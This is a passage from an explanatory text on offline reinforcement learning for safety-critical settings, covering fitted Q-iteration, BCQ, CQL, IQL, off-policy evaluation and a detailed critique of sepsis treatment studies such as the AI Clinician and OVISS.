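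Adversarial training adds worst-case changes of this kind to the inputs while the network learns. It protects mainly against the changes it includes. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (2021) found that policies trained this way were more sensitive than ordinary policies to low-frequency changes, which vary gradually across the image. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, still describes deep policies as sensitive to altered inputs and reports that attacks designed for one algorithm can also work on others.

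These experiments involve deliberate attacks, so they matter most where somebody has a reason to interfere. Dirt on a lens is much less likely to push every pixel in the harmful direction. To guard against an attack, a designer can have a shield check each action against a separate sensor, such as radar, which changes to the camera image do not affect.

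## Learning from records and estimating the result

Hospitals, factories and vehicle fleets keep records of past decisions and what followed them. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy from such records without taking any new actions. This avoids the dangers of exploration, but the agent cannot correct mistakes as Q-learning usually does, by trying an action and seeing what happens.

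### Fitted Q-iteration

Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel (2005), in *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*, set out the basic offline form of Q-learning under the name fitted Q-iteration. It needs only a collection of recorded steps, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The steps can come from any behaviour policy. All Q-values start at zero, and the algorithm then repeats three operations:

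1. For every recorded step, compute the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′) from the current Q-values.
2. Fit a regression model that predicts the target from the state and action.
3. Use the model's predictions as the new Q-values.

In the first round, every target is the reward alone, so the model learns to predict immediate rewards. Each further round adds one more step of future reward to its predictions. The model can be a table of averages, a set of decision trees or a neural network. A DQN that trains on a fixed memory works in nearly the same way, and each refresh of its target network starts a new round.

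Fitted Q-iteration uses all the records in each round, so it typically converges much faster than ordinary Q-learning, according to *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Weaning of Mechanical Ventilation* (2017). Like an agent that replays stored steps, it can also learn from a single accident. Suppose the records contain one crash of the car heading for a wall, and the car has only one possible action in each of the three doomed states. The −100 penalty then reaches the fatal action in the fourth round, without a second crash.

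If the regression is exact, stopping after N rounds reduces the reward by at most 2γᴺB/(1 − γ)², where B is the largest possible reward or penalty. With B = 100, this limit falls below 1 after 94 rounds at γ = 0.9 and after 1,444 rounds at γ = 0.99. The extra rounds require only more computing time.

Because real regressions are not exact, the values may never settle. Ernst and colleagues proved that the values converge when the model predicts a weighted average of the recorded targets and the weights stay the same from round to round. Decision trees with completely random splits can meet this condition. Trees that adapt their splits to the targets gave better results in the team's tests, but they are not guaranteed to converge.

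### When the best-looking action is one nobody tried

Now suppose the car in the doomed states could either brake or steer, but the recorded driver only braked. In a table, steering keeps its starting value of 0. The best value in the last doomed state is then 0 instead of −100, so the penalty doesn't spread to earlier states and the fatal action looks harmless. An agent that was still driving would try steering, crash again and correct the entry, but an offline agent can't do this because it learns only from the record.

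A regression model makes its own guess about actions missing from the records, and the guess can be worse than zero. For example, suppose a patient stays in the same state and can receive one of three doses at each step. A low dose earns a reward of 1 and a medium dose earns 2. A high dose is toxic and earns −20, but nobody has ever given it. With γ = 0.9 and a straight line fitted through the recorded doses, fitted Q-iteration produces these values:

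| Round | Low | Medium | High (never recorded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 8.1 |
| After many rounds | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| True optimal values | 19 | 20 | −2 |

The line fits every recorded dose perfectly. But in every round, the maximum in the target is the estimate for the high dose, and this unsupported estimate feeds into the values of the other two doses. The greedy policy always gives the high dose, which has an estimated value of 30 but a true value of −200. Another million records of low and medium doses would not change the estimates or the policy.

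In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named this problem extrapolation error. They trained two actor-critic agents on the same data from a simulated hopping robot. One agent chose the actions that produced the data. The other only learned from the data, and it did much worse in every trial. In another test, an agent learned from a million steps taken by an expert. It soon began to prefer actions the expert had not taken, and its value estimates diverged.

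Overestimation from noise shrinks as data accumulate, but extrapolation error remains until someone tries the action missing from the records. The offline corrections therefore steer the agent away from such actions.

### Restricting the maximum to familiar actions

Batch-constrained Q-learning, or BCQ, leaves unfamiliar actions out of the maximum. In the version for a fixed list of actions, a second model estimates the behaviour policy's probability b(a|s) for each action. The target is then

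target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′), over actions with b(a′|s′) > k × (the largest b in s′)

With k = 0 this is ordinary Q-learning, and with k near 1 it imitates the most common action. If clinicians choose three treatments 60%, 38% and 2% of the time, k = 0.3 sets the cutoff at 18% (0.3 × 60%) and excludes only the third. In the dosing example, the rule excludes the high dose and gives the correct values of 19 and 20 for the others.

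Fujimoto and colleagues proved that in a deterministic problem, a table-based version of BCQ does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any recorded state. The guarantee does not cover harm that happens by chance, because the records may contain no example of a rare injury. How often an action appears in the records is also a poor measure of its safety, so BCQ keeps a harmful treatment that clinicians use often and discards a good one that they use rarely.

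The restriction may leave little room for improvement. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019) trained agents on ten million recorded steps for each of nine Atari games. BCQ beat all the other offline methods in every game, but in most games it only matched the partly trained DQN that had produced the data, with that agent's random actions removed. Fujimoto and colleagues described the result as closer to "robust imitation" than to true learning from records.

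### Lowering the values of unfamiliar actions

Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, keeps all actions in the maximum but adds a charge to the training loss. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give this form:

loss = α [ ln Σ exp Q(s, a) − average Q of the recorded actions ] + ½ [ target − Q(s, a) ]²

The sum is over all actions, and α is now the weight of the charge, not a step size. The highest Q-values dominate the logarithm, so the charge pushes those down while it pushes the Q-values of the recorded actions up. After the first round of the dosing example, the low, medium and high doses have values of 1, 2 and 3. If the two recorded doses, low and medium, are equally common, the charge pushes the high dose's value down with a strength of 0.67α and pushes the low and medium doses' values up with strengths of 0.41α and 0.26α.

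The right α is hard to find. With the straight-line model, the high dose has the highest estimated value when α is below 0.5, and the low dose does when α is above 0.5. No α makes the medium dose the best choice, because a straight line cannot peak in the middle. A neural network's estimates can peak there, but the designer has no safe trials for tuning α.

Kumar and colleagues proved that, with a large enough α, a version of the method never overestimates the average value of the policy it learns. Individual entries can still be too high, particularly for common actions. In their analysis, if the new policy always takes an action that had probability b in the records, the method deducts α(1/b − 1) at each step, which is α for an action taken half the time, 9α for one taken 10% of the time and 99α for one taken 1% of the time. A rare treatment therefore has to look much better than the usual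 one before the agent will recommend it.

In experiments, CQL's final return was often two to five times that of earlier methods. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that CQL's performance on two simulated movement tasks fell as the share of random data rose. A designer who applies CQL's approach to a cost value has to reverse the direction of its bias, as with clipped double Q-learning.

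### Learning only from recorded actions

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, avoid asking the model about unrecorded actions at all. Their method, IQL, learns a separate value V(s) for each state from the Q-values of the actions recorded there. It chooses V to minimise the average of

weight × [ Q(s, a) − V(s) ]²

where the weight is τ for actions with a Q-value above V and 1 − τ for those below it. At τ = 0.5, V is the ordinary average. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best recorded action. The target for Q is then r + γV(s′), with no maximum over actions. The final policy imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with a Q-value well above V.

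In the dosing example with equal numbers of low and medium doses, V is 15 at τ = 0.5, 17 at τ = 0.7 and 19 at τ = 0.9. The best policy within the records has a value of 20. If only 10% of the records contain the medium dose, V at τ = 0.7 drops to 12.1, only slightly above the clinicians' mixture, which has a value of 11.

The separate V matters for safety. Suppose a treatment returns 10 in 90% of cases and −100 in the rest, for an average of −1. If the designer applied the same uneven weights directly to the outcomes, with τ = 0.9, the treatment would appear to be worth 8.7, because good luck would be counted as a good choice. In IQL, Q averages over luck in the usual way, and only V gives more weight to better actions.

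IQL still needs tuning. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that setting τ too high cut IQL's total return by 16%, and not rescaling rewards cut it by 17%. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) still uses IQL as a component, building a newer type of policy on it, and gives 0.7 as the typical value of τ.

Staying close to the records conflicts with a safety limit when the records contain unsafe behaviour. Hu and colleagues point out that deleting the unsafe episodes also deletes some of the most rewarding steps, and that an agent should ideally combine the safe parts of different episodes. A Lagrange multiplier is hard to use offline because it depends on an estimate of harm. If the records cover too few situations, a wrong estimate can make the agent reckless or too cautious. This may help explain BCQ-Lag's poor results in their benchmark. Wei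 likewise calls full coverage an impractical assumption, and describes a 2024 actor-critic method that guarantees safe improvement under partial coverage.

### Learning which treatments to avoid

Records may contain too little data to identify the best treatment but enough to show that a particular treatment usually ends badly. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for identifying such treatments. A medical dead-end is a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows, so it lies outside the safe set.

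Their agent learns a Q-value, Q_D, from a reward of −1 for death and 0 for everything else, without discounting. The result lies between −1 and 0. If the values are exact, −Q_D(s, a) is the lowest probability of death that anyone could achieve after giving treatment a. The method then limits how often a policy π may choose the treatment:

π(a|s) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

If a treatment leads to death at least 80% of the time even with the best later care, a policy may choose it at most 20% of the time, and never if death is certain. A second network, trained with a reward of +1 for recovery, serves as a check because it should estimate a low chance of recovery wherever death looks certain.

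They trained both networks with Double DQN on records of 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system raised a red flag when the estimated chance of death passed 25% and the chance of recovery fell below 75%, so a flag indicates high risk, not a proven dead-end. Up to 48 hours before the end of the record, it identified 2.7% of the patients who later died as already in a dead-end and raised false alarms for 0.2% of survivors. The test group had 282 deaths and 2,660 survivors, so that is about eight correct warnings and five false ones.

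Taking the maximum causes errors here too, because an untested treatment that looks survivable makes a hopeless state look less hopeless. These errors lead to missed warnings more than to false ones. To limit the damage, Fatemi and colleagues judged each state by its median treatment instead of its best one. They acknowledge that extrapolation probably still occurred and that they did not test the system on another hospital's patients. *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) builds on this work by learning the distribution of outcomes instead of the average. Its method gave warnings 10 hours earlier on average and increased detection by 20%.

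### When the sickest patients get the drug

All of these methods assume that the state includes everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. A factor of this kind is a confounder, and leaving one out can reverse the apparent effect of a treatment. Suppose a drug lowers the death rate in both severe and mild cases, and doctors give it mostly to severe ones:

| Patients | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without the drug |
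|---|---|---|
| 1,000 severe cases | 320 of 800 (40%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| 1,000 mild cases | 10 of 200 (5%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| All 2,000 | 330 of 1,000 (33%) | 180 of 1,000 (18%) |

If the state includes how ill each patient is, the agent learns to give the drug to everyone. If the state leaves out severity, all the patients share one row of the table, the drug appears to nearly double the risk of death, and the agent withholds it. Ten times as many records would only make the misleading comparison more precise. CQL and the other offline corrections do not help, because giving and withholding the drug are both common in the data.

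*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) reports a related failure with real sepsis records. The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the most severely ill patients. Most such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so minimal treatment, which was rare in their records, looked better.

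No statistical test can show that the records include every confounder, so someone who knows the disease has to judge whether anything important is missing, such as a patient's appearance or a family's wishes. The designer can also leave out a confounder that the hospital recorded, for example by keeping only the last dose of a drug when the total dose affects the outcome.

If a confounder may be missing, the policy's value is better estimated as a range. In *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) assume a limit on how strongly the hidden factor influenced decisions and calculate the worst value the policy could have. Their efficient method applies when the factor mainly affects one decision in the sequence. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives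 similar ranges for processes that continue indefinitely. Another check is to test for an effect that cannot exist. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) did this in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* by testing whether their treatment rule was linked to deaths in odd rather than even time blocks.

### Estimating a policy's value without using it

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new policy would do from records of somebody else's decisions. Importance sampling does this by giving more weight to the records that resemble what the new policy would have done. The weight of a record is the product, over all its steps, of

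π(a|s) / b(a|s)

where π is the new policy's probability of the recorded action and b is the behaviour policy's. If clinicians gave a drug to 20% of similar patients and the new rule always gives it, each treated patient has a weight of 5 and each untreated patient a weight of 0.

The ordinary estimate averages weight × return over all records. It is correct on average but can vary wildly. The weighted estimate divides by the total weight instead of the number of records:

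value = Σ wG / Σ w

This keeps the estimate within the range of the observed returns and greatly reduces its variance, but adds a bias. With a single record, the weight cancels and the estimate is that patient's outcome under the clinicians' care. The bias shrinks as more records contribute.

Fitted Q-evaluation takes the other approach and learns the new policy's Q-values by regression. It works like fitted Q-iteration, except that the target contains the action the policy would choose in the next state instead of the best one:

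target = r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

The estimate averages the resulting values over the patients' starting states. It can use every record, including those in which clinicians chose differently from the policy, so its variance is low. Its bias comes from the regression, and *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) notes that this bias is hard to measure.

In the dosing example, fitted Q-evaluation with the same straight line returns 30 for the policy that always gives the high dose, the same wrong answer as before. Importance sampling instead gives every record a weight of zero and returns no estimate. This is much more useful, because the designer learns that the records contain no evidence about this policy.

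Doubly robust methods start from a fitted model's estimate and use importance weights to correct its errors on the recorded steps. They reduce variance, but the weighted version that Gottesman and colleagues tested also carried over some of the fitted model's upward bias. Their learned sepsis policy looked better than the physicians' care by that estimate, but the apparent advantage disappeared when they used weighted importance sampling without a model.

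### Eight records out of 10,000

Importance sampling has very little data to use when care involves many steps. Suppose a rule names one treatment at each of 20 steps, and clinicians choose that treatment 70% of the time, independently at each step. The share of records that follow the rule throughout is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08%, so only about eight of 10,000 records have a nonzero weight.

Each of those eight patients has a weight of about 1,250. If survival is worth 100 and death 0, each matching survivor adds 12.5 to the ordinary estimate. If 12 patients happened to match instead and all survived, the estimate would be 150, although no policy can score above 100. The weighted estimate is the survival rate among the matching patients. If six of eight survive, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 97%, which is too wide to reliably distinguish an excellent rule from a dangerous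 one.

The effective sample size measures this loss when the weights vary:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

Four records with equal weights have an effective size of 4. If one of them has ten times the weight of each of the others, the effective size is 1.6.

Analysts often soften the learned rule before they evaluate it. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) evaluated a policy that follows the learned rule 90% of the time and imitates clinicians otherwise. When a clinician's recorded action differs from the rule's, the record then gets less weight, but not zero. In the example, softening raises the effective sample size from 8 to about 26, but the estimate describes the softened policy rather than the original rule.

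Shortening the rule may be more useful. After five steps, about 1,700 of the 10,000 records still match the rule, so a hospital could evaluate "follow the rule for five steps, then let clinicians decide" with far more confidence than the full 20-step rule.

The clinicians' probabilities are also unknown, so the analyst has to estimate them. *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* (2018) found that estimating them from the same records gives a lower average error than using the true probabilities. But systematic errors in the estimates multiply across steps. If the estimated probability is 65% when the true one is 70%, at all 20 steps for one group of patients, those patients get more than four times the weight they should.

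### Judging an offline result

A reviewer can start by counting how often clinicians took each recommended action in similar states. If the policy often recommends actions that clinicians rarely took in such states, its estimated value depends mostly on extrapolation. Even 30 similar cases without a death are compatible with a death rate of up to about 10%. The reviewer should also ask clinicians about any reasons for their decisions that the records leave out.

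Every importance sampling estimate should be reported with its effective sample size. An estimate that rests on eight patients should not be the basis for any decision, even if the project started with thousands of records. Translating the estimated value into outcomes also helps. In the sepsis study by Gottesman and colleagues, a model-based estimate put the learned policy's value at 70, even though a value of 50 already corresponded to no deaths.

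Next, the designer should retrain the agent with different reward weights and discount factors and see how many recommendations change. The designer should test other choices that look harmless in the same way. Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients' measurements into 100 clusters to serve as states, then repeated the clustering from different random starting points. The resulting policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices, and agreement fell to 14% with 200 clusters. The available actions also affected the recommendations. An agent that could only decide when to put patients on a ventilator did so noticeably more often than clinicians, and the excess disappeared when it could also choose fluids and drugs.

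The length of a time step affects both the policy and its evaluation. Sun and Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same sepsis patients, using BCQ. Policies with one-hour and two-hour steps did best overall when training used a fixed model of clinicians' behaviour, but the pattern changed when a neural network replaced that model. Shorter steps can capture rapid changes in a patient, but they also add steps to each record. An 80-hour stay contains 20 four-hour steps or 80 one-hour steps. If clinicians agree with the policy 70% of the time at four-hour steps, eight stays in 10,000 match it throughout. To get the same number of full matches with one-hour steps, they would have to agree 91% of the time.

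Simple baselines help test whether the evaluation can distinguish good policies from bad ones. They should include the clinicians' actual results, a policy that imitates the most common action, a one-line rule such as a blood-pressure threshold, a policy that treats at random, and one that never treats. Gottesman and colleagues found that the estimates for random treatment and no treatment had medians close to the physicians' and very wide ranges. An evaluation that cannot rule out never treating as a good policy is weak evidence for any more complicated policy.

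A policy that passes these checks is ready for a prospective test, on new cases. The test can begin silently, with the system recording its recommendations but not showing them to clinicians. This reveals faulty data feeds and patients unlike those in its training data without putting anyone at risk, but it can't show whether following the recommendations would help. That requires a trial that randomly assigns patients to care with or without the system, which also balances unrecorded confounders. Such a trial needs about 1,470 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 40% to 35%.

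## Intensive care: treatment rules learned from patient records

Sepsis looks like a good problem for offline reinforcement learning because clinicians adjust treatment many times over several days, the right dose depends on how the patient has responded so far, and hospital databases hold thousands of sepsis cases with their outcomes. In septic shock, the most severe form, blood pressure falls dangerously low. Clinicians respond with fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. The first vasopressor is normally norepinephrine. If that is not enough, guidelines suggest adding a second, vasopressin, but give little guidance on exactly when.

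### The AI Clinician

Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published the best-known early attempt, the AI Clinician, in 2018. They cut patients' records into four-hour steps and grouped the measurements into 750 clusters, which served as states. They divided the doses of fluid and of vasopressor into five levels each, giving 25 possible actions. The agent received a reward of 100 if the patient survived and −100 if not. They estimated the transition probabilities from the records and computed a policy from them. The method was therefore model-based and not Q-learning, but it faces the same difficulties with recorded data. They concluded that the system's treatments were better on average than the clinicians', according to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, an intensive-care review of a later study.

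A table with 750 states and 25 actions has 18,750 entries. Even with 250,000 recorded steps, each entry would have only about 13 examples on average, and many would have far fewer because clinicians rarely give large doses to patients who seem stable.

Komorowski and colleagues also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses had been close to the recommended ones. But a useless rule, such as "never give a vasopressor", can produce the same result. The sickest patients receive the largest doses and die most often, so mortality is lowest among patients who received no vasopressor, as the rule recommends.

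In 2019 Russell Jeter and colleagues questioned whether the system had learned optimal treatments, and examined the doses it proposed for individual patients instead of the averages. That year Omer Gottesman and colleagues, whose own sepsis policies had tended to withhold treatment from the sickest patients, published guidelines for judging such work. They advised readers to ask whether the system had access to everything that influenced the clinicians, how many records were relevant to the proposed policy, and whether the policy would behave as intended on future patients. Komorowski and colleagues responded to reviews of their work with a more detailed account of their methods, which could clear up misunderstandings about the algorithm but did not test it on new patients.

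Deep Q-networks (DQNs) had similar problems. In 2020, MingYu Lu and colleagues reported that a DQN variant trained on sepsis records could recommend substantially different treatments after changes to the input features, the time step, the reward or just the random seed.

### OVISS: one drug and one decision an hour

Kalimouttou and colleagues addressed a much narrower problem in their OVISS study, published in *JAMA* in March 2025. All their patients were already receiving norepinephrine, and the agent decided once an hour whether to start vasopressin. It did not choose a dose or decide when to stop the drug.

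Kalimouttou and colleagues studied 14,453 patients. They trained the agent on 3,608 from five California hospitals, then evaluated it on 628 others from the same hospitals and on 10,217 from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States. The state combined fixed characteristics such as age with 14 hourly features. These included blood pressure, norepinephrine dose, lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen) and the SOFA score, which rates the failure of six organ systems on a scale from 0 to 24. Each record ended when the patient had been off norepinephrine for 12 hours, left intensive care or reached 120 hours.

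OVISS used fitted Q-iteration, according to The Bottom Line, so it is a direct application of offline Q-learning. Unlike CQL, it included no penalty in training for choosing actions that clinicians had never taken in a similar state. This matters because the learned rule differs greatly from what clinicians did.

| Records | Patients | Clinicians started vasopressin | Rule would start it | Median norepinephrine dose at the start, clinicians / rule (µg/kg/min) |
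|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Boston hospital | 3,056 | 1,485 | 2,649 | 0.28 / 0.16 |
| 208 hospitals across the US | 910 | 179 | 813 | 0.68 / 0.35 |
| 18 Pennsylvania hospitals | 6,251 | 1,522 | 5,422 | 0.60 / 0.20 |
| All three | 10,217 | 3,186 (31%) | 8,884 (87%) | 0.37 / 0.20 |

The rule differed from clinicians more in who got vasopressin than in when they got it. It would have given the drug to at least 5,698 patients who never received it, more than half of the external group. It also tended to start while patients were less ill, at a median SOFA score of 7 compared with 9. News reports summarised the rule as "start earlier", but it started the drug a median of 4 hours after the onset of shock, compared with 5 for clinicians, and in the Boston records it started an hour later than clinicians did.

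Of the 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and clinicians also gave it, only 338 (14%) started the drug in the hour the rule recommended.

The databases also differ in the share of patients who were on a ventilator at the onset of shock, with about 1% in Boston and 57% in Pennsylvania. This gap is probably due more to how each database records ventilation than to differences between the patients, and the agent uses ventilation as part of the state. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, add that the Boston and 208-hospital databases do not allow reliable identification of septic shock by the standard criteria. Testing on several databases is still better than testing on one, but some of the agent's inputs may have had different meanings in different databases.

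### How much a death counts in the reward

Where the AI Clinician had a single reward for survival, OVISS rewarded short-term improvements as well. The Bottom Line lists the points:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| The patient dies | −20, in the final hour |
| The patient survives the hour | +1 |
| Lactate falls over the next six hours | +1 |
| Low blood pressure recovers to at least 65 mmHg over the next four hours | +1 |
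| The SOFA score falls over the next six hours | +3 |
| The norepinephrine dose falls over the next four hours | +1 |

Frequent rewards make learning easier, but together they can outweigh the penalty for death. The Bottom Line gives the example of one patient who leaves for an ordinary ward after 24 hours and another who dies after 44 hours. Both patients score 24 (44 − 20 for the second) if we count only the one point per hour survived and the 20-point penalty for death.

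Discounting makes the comparison worse. OVISS used a discount factor of 0.99 per hour, which gives the patient who died a higher total at the start of treatment (22.8) than the other patient (21.4).

The hourly point also favours slow recovery, much as the bonus for staying undamaged kept an agent circling. A record ends once the patient is out of shock, so the agent collects 21 discounted points for survival if the patient recovers in a day, but 70 if the patient survives and remains in shock for all 120 hours. Rewards for improvement favour faster recovery, so the agent did not necessarily learn to prolong shock, but a higher total does not necessarily mean a better outcome.

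Each reward for improvement depends on the patient's condition several hours later, although Q-values already include future rewards. The Bottom Line warns that this counts some benefits twice, but it can count them more than twice. Suppose a patient's SOFA score falls by one point at hour 10 and stays there. If the reward compares each hour with the hour six hours later, every hour from 4 to 9 earns 3 points. This small improvement is then worth 18 points before discounting, nearly as much as avoiding death.

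This matters particularly for vasopressin because the drug reduces the need for norepinephrine. Randomised trials have shown that effect but not a clear reduction in deaths. The OVISS reward gives points directly for a lower norepinephrine dose. A lower dose can also earn points through the SOFA score, which in its usual form rates a norepinephrine dose above 0.1 µg/kg/min as one point worse than a lower dose and does not count vasopressin. An agent could therefore collect reward by replacing some norepinephrine with vasopressin, even if no more patients survived. This may partly explain why the rule starts vasopressin in 87% of patients, although the published results are not enough to tell.

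Murray and colleagues likewise warn that small repeated rewards can add up to more than the penalty for death. They propose repeating the analysis with a penalty that the other rewards cannot outweigh. If a patient earned all 7 available points every hour and died in the last of the 120 hours, the penalty would have to be about 1,600 instead of 20. No real patient would earn that many points, so a smaller penalty would be enough in practice, but 20 is far too low.

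### What happened when the settings changed

Kalimouttou and colleagues also tried lower discount factors, 0.95 and 0.90. Murray and colleagues object that all the values from 0.90 to 0.99 put heavy weight on long-term results, and they suggest also trying 0.5 to 0.7. But when decisions are hourly, even 0.95 gives little weight to results two days away. In the first hour, a death in the 48th hour counts as −12.5 at a discount factor of 0.99, −1.8 at 0.95 and −0.14 at 0.90. At the two lower settings, the agent makes its early decisions almost entirely to improve the short-term measurements.

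That may help explain why agreement with the rule was less strongly linked to survival at 0.95. In the main analysis, the odds ratio for death associated with agreement was 0.81, where 1 means no difference. At 0.95, the ratio was 0.91, and its confidence interval included 1.

| Analysis | Odds ratio for death | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis, three external databases | 0.81 | 0.73 to 0.91 |
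| Discount factor of 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.79 to 1.11 |
| Pennsylvania records, with features of the hospital and unit added | 0.87 | 0.75 to 1.01 |
| Two-hour steps | not significant | |
| Equal reward weights | not significant | |

The last two rows are harder to dismiss. A clinician has no medical reason to prefer a decision every hour to one every two hours, so a benefit that depends on that choice is fragile. The reward test has been described in two ways. The Bottom Line says it gave equal weights to every component except death, which could mean little more than cutting the SOFA reward from 3 points to 1. If so, the finding depends on a number that nobody derived from patients' preferences or from data. Murray and colleagues say the test diluted the importance of death, in which case the weaker result is unsurprising.

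A result that isn't statistically significant does not show that the rule has no benefit, because each variant produces a new rule that matches a different set of records. A hospital considering the rule would still need a reason to believe that the favourable version is the right one.

### Did patients do better when clinicians agreed with the rule?

The study's first evidence for the rule comes from weighted importance sampling, which put the rule's average reward 31 points above the clinicians', with a confidence interval from 15 to 52. The rule also did better on each part of the reward considered separately, with advantages between 25 and 35 each for death, blood pressure, SOFA score, norepinephrine and lactate. These add up to far more than 31, so they must be on a different scale from the total. Points on either scale are hard to translate into lives saved.

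For the 628 patients from the California hospitals who were held out of training, the estimated advantage was 15 points, with an interval from −48 to 129. This interval is too wide to rule out substantial harm, even though these patients came from the same hospitals as the training data.

The other evidence is the odds ratio of 0.81. To calculate it, Kalimouttou and colleagues treated each hour of each patient's stay as an observation and checked whether the clinician's action matched the rule. They then compared the odds of death after matching and non-matching hours, weighting the observations to balance the patients' recorded characteristics. About 41% of the external patients died in hospital. If the ratio applied to the whole stay, which is only a rough reading, that share would fall to about 36%.

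A fall of five percentage points in mortality would be a large effect for this drug. Murray and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of randomised trials of vasopressin and related drugs, in which patients given the drugs had 0.95 times the risk of death of patients treated without them, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. The rough OVISS figure corresponds to a ratio of about 0.88, near the favourable end of that interval. Timing the drug for each patient might improve on the average trial result, but the difference is a reason for caution.

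The Bottom Line raises several concerns about the weighting. Because the rule and the clinicians often disagreed, a few matching records could dominate the estimate. Kalimouttou and colleagues capped the weights to prevent this, which introduces a bias whose size depends on how many they capped. The weights and the comparison also depend on a model of what clinicians normally do, and The Bottom Line notes that the study gives no figures for that model's accuracy. Matching records are also probably most common in straightforward cases, whereas a doctor would want help with the difficult ones.

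The simple rules in the comparison were also weak baselines. One started vasopressin when lactate exceeded 4 mmol/L, another when norepinephrine exceeded 0.7 µg/kg/min, and a third when blood pressure was still low more than 12 hours after the onset of shock. All three did worse than the clinicians. But clinicians who started vasopressin did so below a norepinephrine dose of 0.7 in about three-quarters of cases, so the second rule starts the drug later than most of them would. Murray and colleagues suggest fairer baselines, such as a lactate above 2, a norepinephrine dose above 0.25 or a delay of six hours. Without such a comparison, nobody can tell whether the hospital needs a learned rule or just a lower threshold.

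### A hidden factor of modest size would be enough

Agreement with the rule might be correlated with something else that keeps patients alive. Kalimouttou and colleagues lacked data on the source of the infection and on how soon clinicians brought it under control, for example by draining an abscess. Murray and colleagues note that data on antibiotics and bacterial cultures were also missing. Kalimouttou and colleagues mention that early vasopressin may be a sign of closer monitoring. A team that watches its patients closely may start vasopressin early and also find the abscess early, and an analysis of the records would attribute the benefit of both to the drug.

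The E-value measures how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to explain the whole association. For a ratio of risks R greater than 1, it is

E = R + √(R(R − 1))

For a common outcome such as death in septic shock, analysts approximate the risk ratio by the square root of the odds ratio. Here the odds ratio is 0.81, so the risk ratio is about 0.9. Because 0.9 is less than 1, the formula uses its inverse, 1.11, and gives an E of 1.46, the figure that Kalimouttou and colleagues report. A hidden factor could therefore explain the result if it raised the chance of agreement with the rule by 46% and lowered the risk of death by a similar ratio.

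The same calculation for the weaker end of the confidence interval, 0.91, gives 1.27. A factor of that strength would be enough to make the result statistically compatible with no benefit. Controlling the infection is one of the main aims of sepsis treatment, so an association of this size seems plausible.

One of the study's secondary results adds to the suspicion. Patients whose treatment agreed with the rule had less than half the odds of needing kidney replacement therapy (odds ratio 0.47, interval 0.46 to 0.49). A drug effect of that size would be surprising. Vasopressin may protect the kidneys by raising the pressure at which they filter blood, but randomised trials have not found much improvement in kidney function, according to The Bottom Line. A difference between the patients is at least as plausible an explanation.

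As a check, Kalimouttou and colleagues looked for an effect the rule could not have, a link between agreement with it and deaths in odd rather than even time blocks. They found no significant link, but the estimated ratio was 1.17, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.44. That interval includes 1.23, which is the reported benefit of 0.81 expressed in the other direction, so the test could not rule out a false association as large as the finding itself. They also examined a policy of starting vasopressin in everyone two hours after shock began. Its ratio was 1.10 (0.94 to 1.30), which gave no sign that earlier treatment for all would save lives.

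### When the record puts a measurement before its cause

Turning a hospital record into states and actions can introduce errors that no learning algorithm will correct. Nurses and monitors record measurements at irregular times, and researchers usually group them into equal time steps. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 55 at 10:00, a nurse starts vasopressin at 10:10, and the pressure is 68 at 10:20 and 72 at 10:40. A program that averages the readings for each hour records a pressure of 65 and that the nurse started the drug during that hour.

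The agent's training data then contain a patient who received vasopressin at an average pressure of 65, although the clinician saw a pressure of 55 and the drug caused part of the rise. The agent therefore credits the later outcome to the wrong state. It may conclude, for example, that vasopressin works poorly at a pressure of 65, because the patients who seem to have started it there were sicker than the average suggests. At the bedside the error takes a different form, because at 10:00 the agent does not yet have the 10:40 reading to include in its average.

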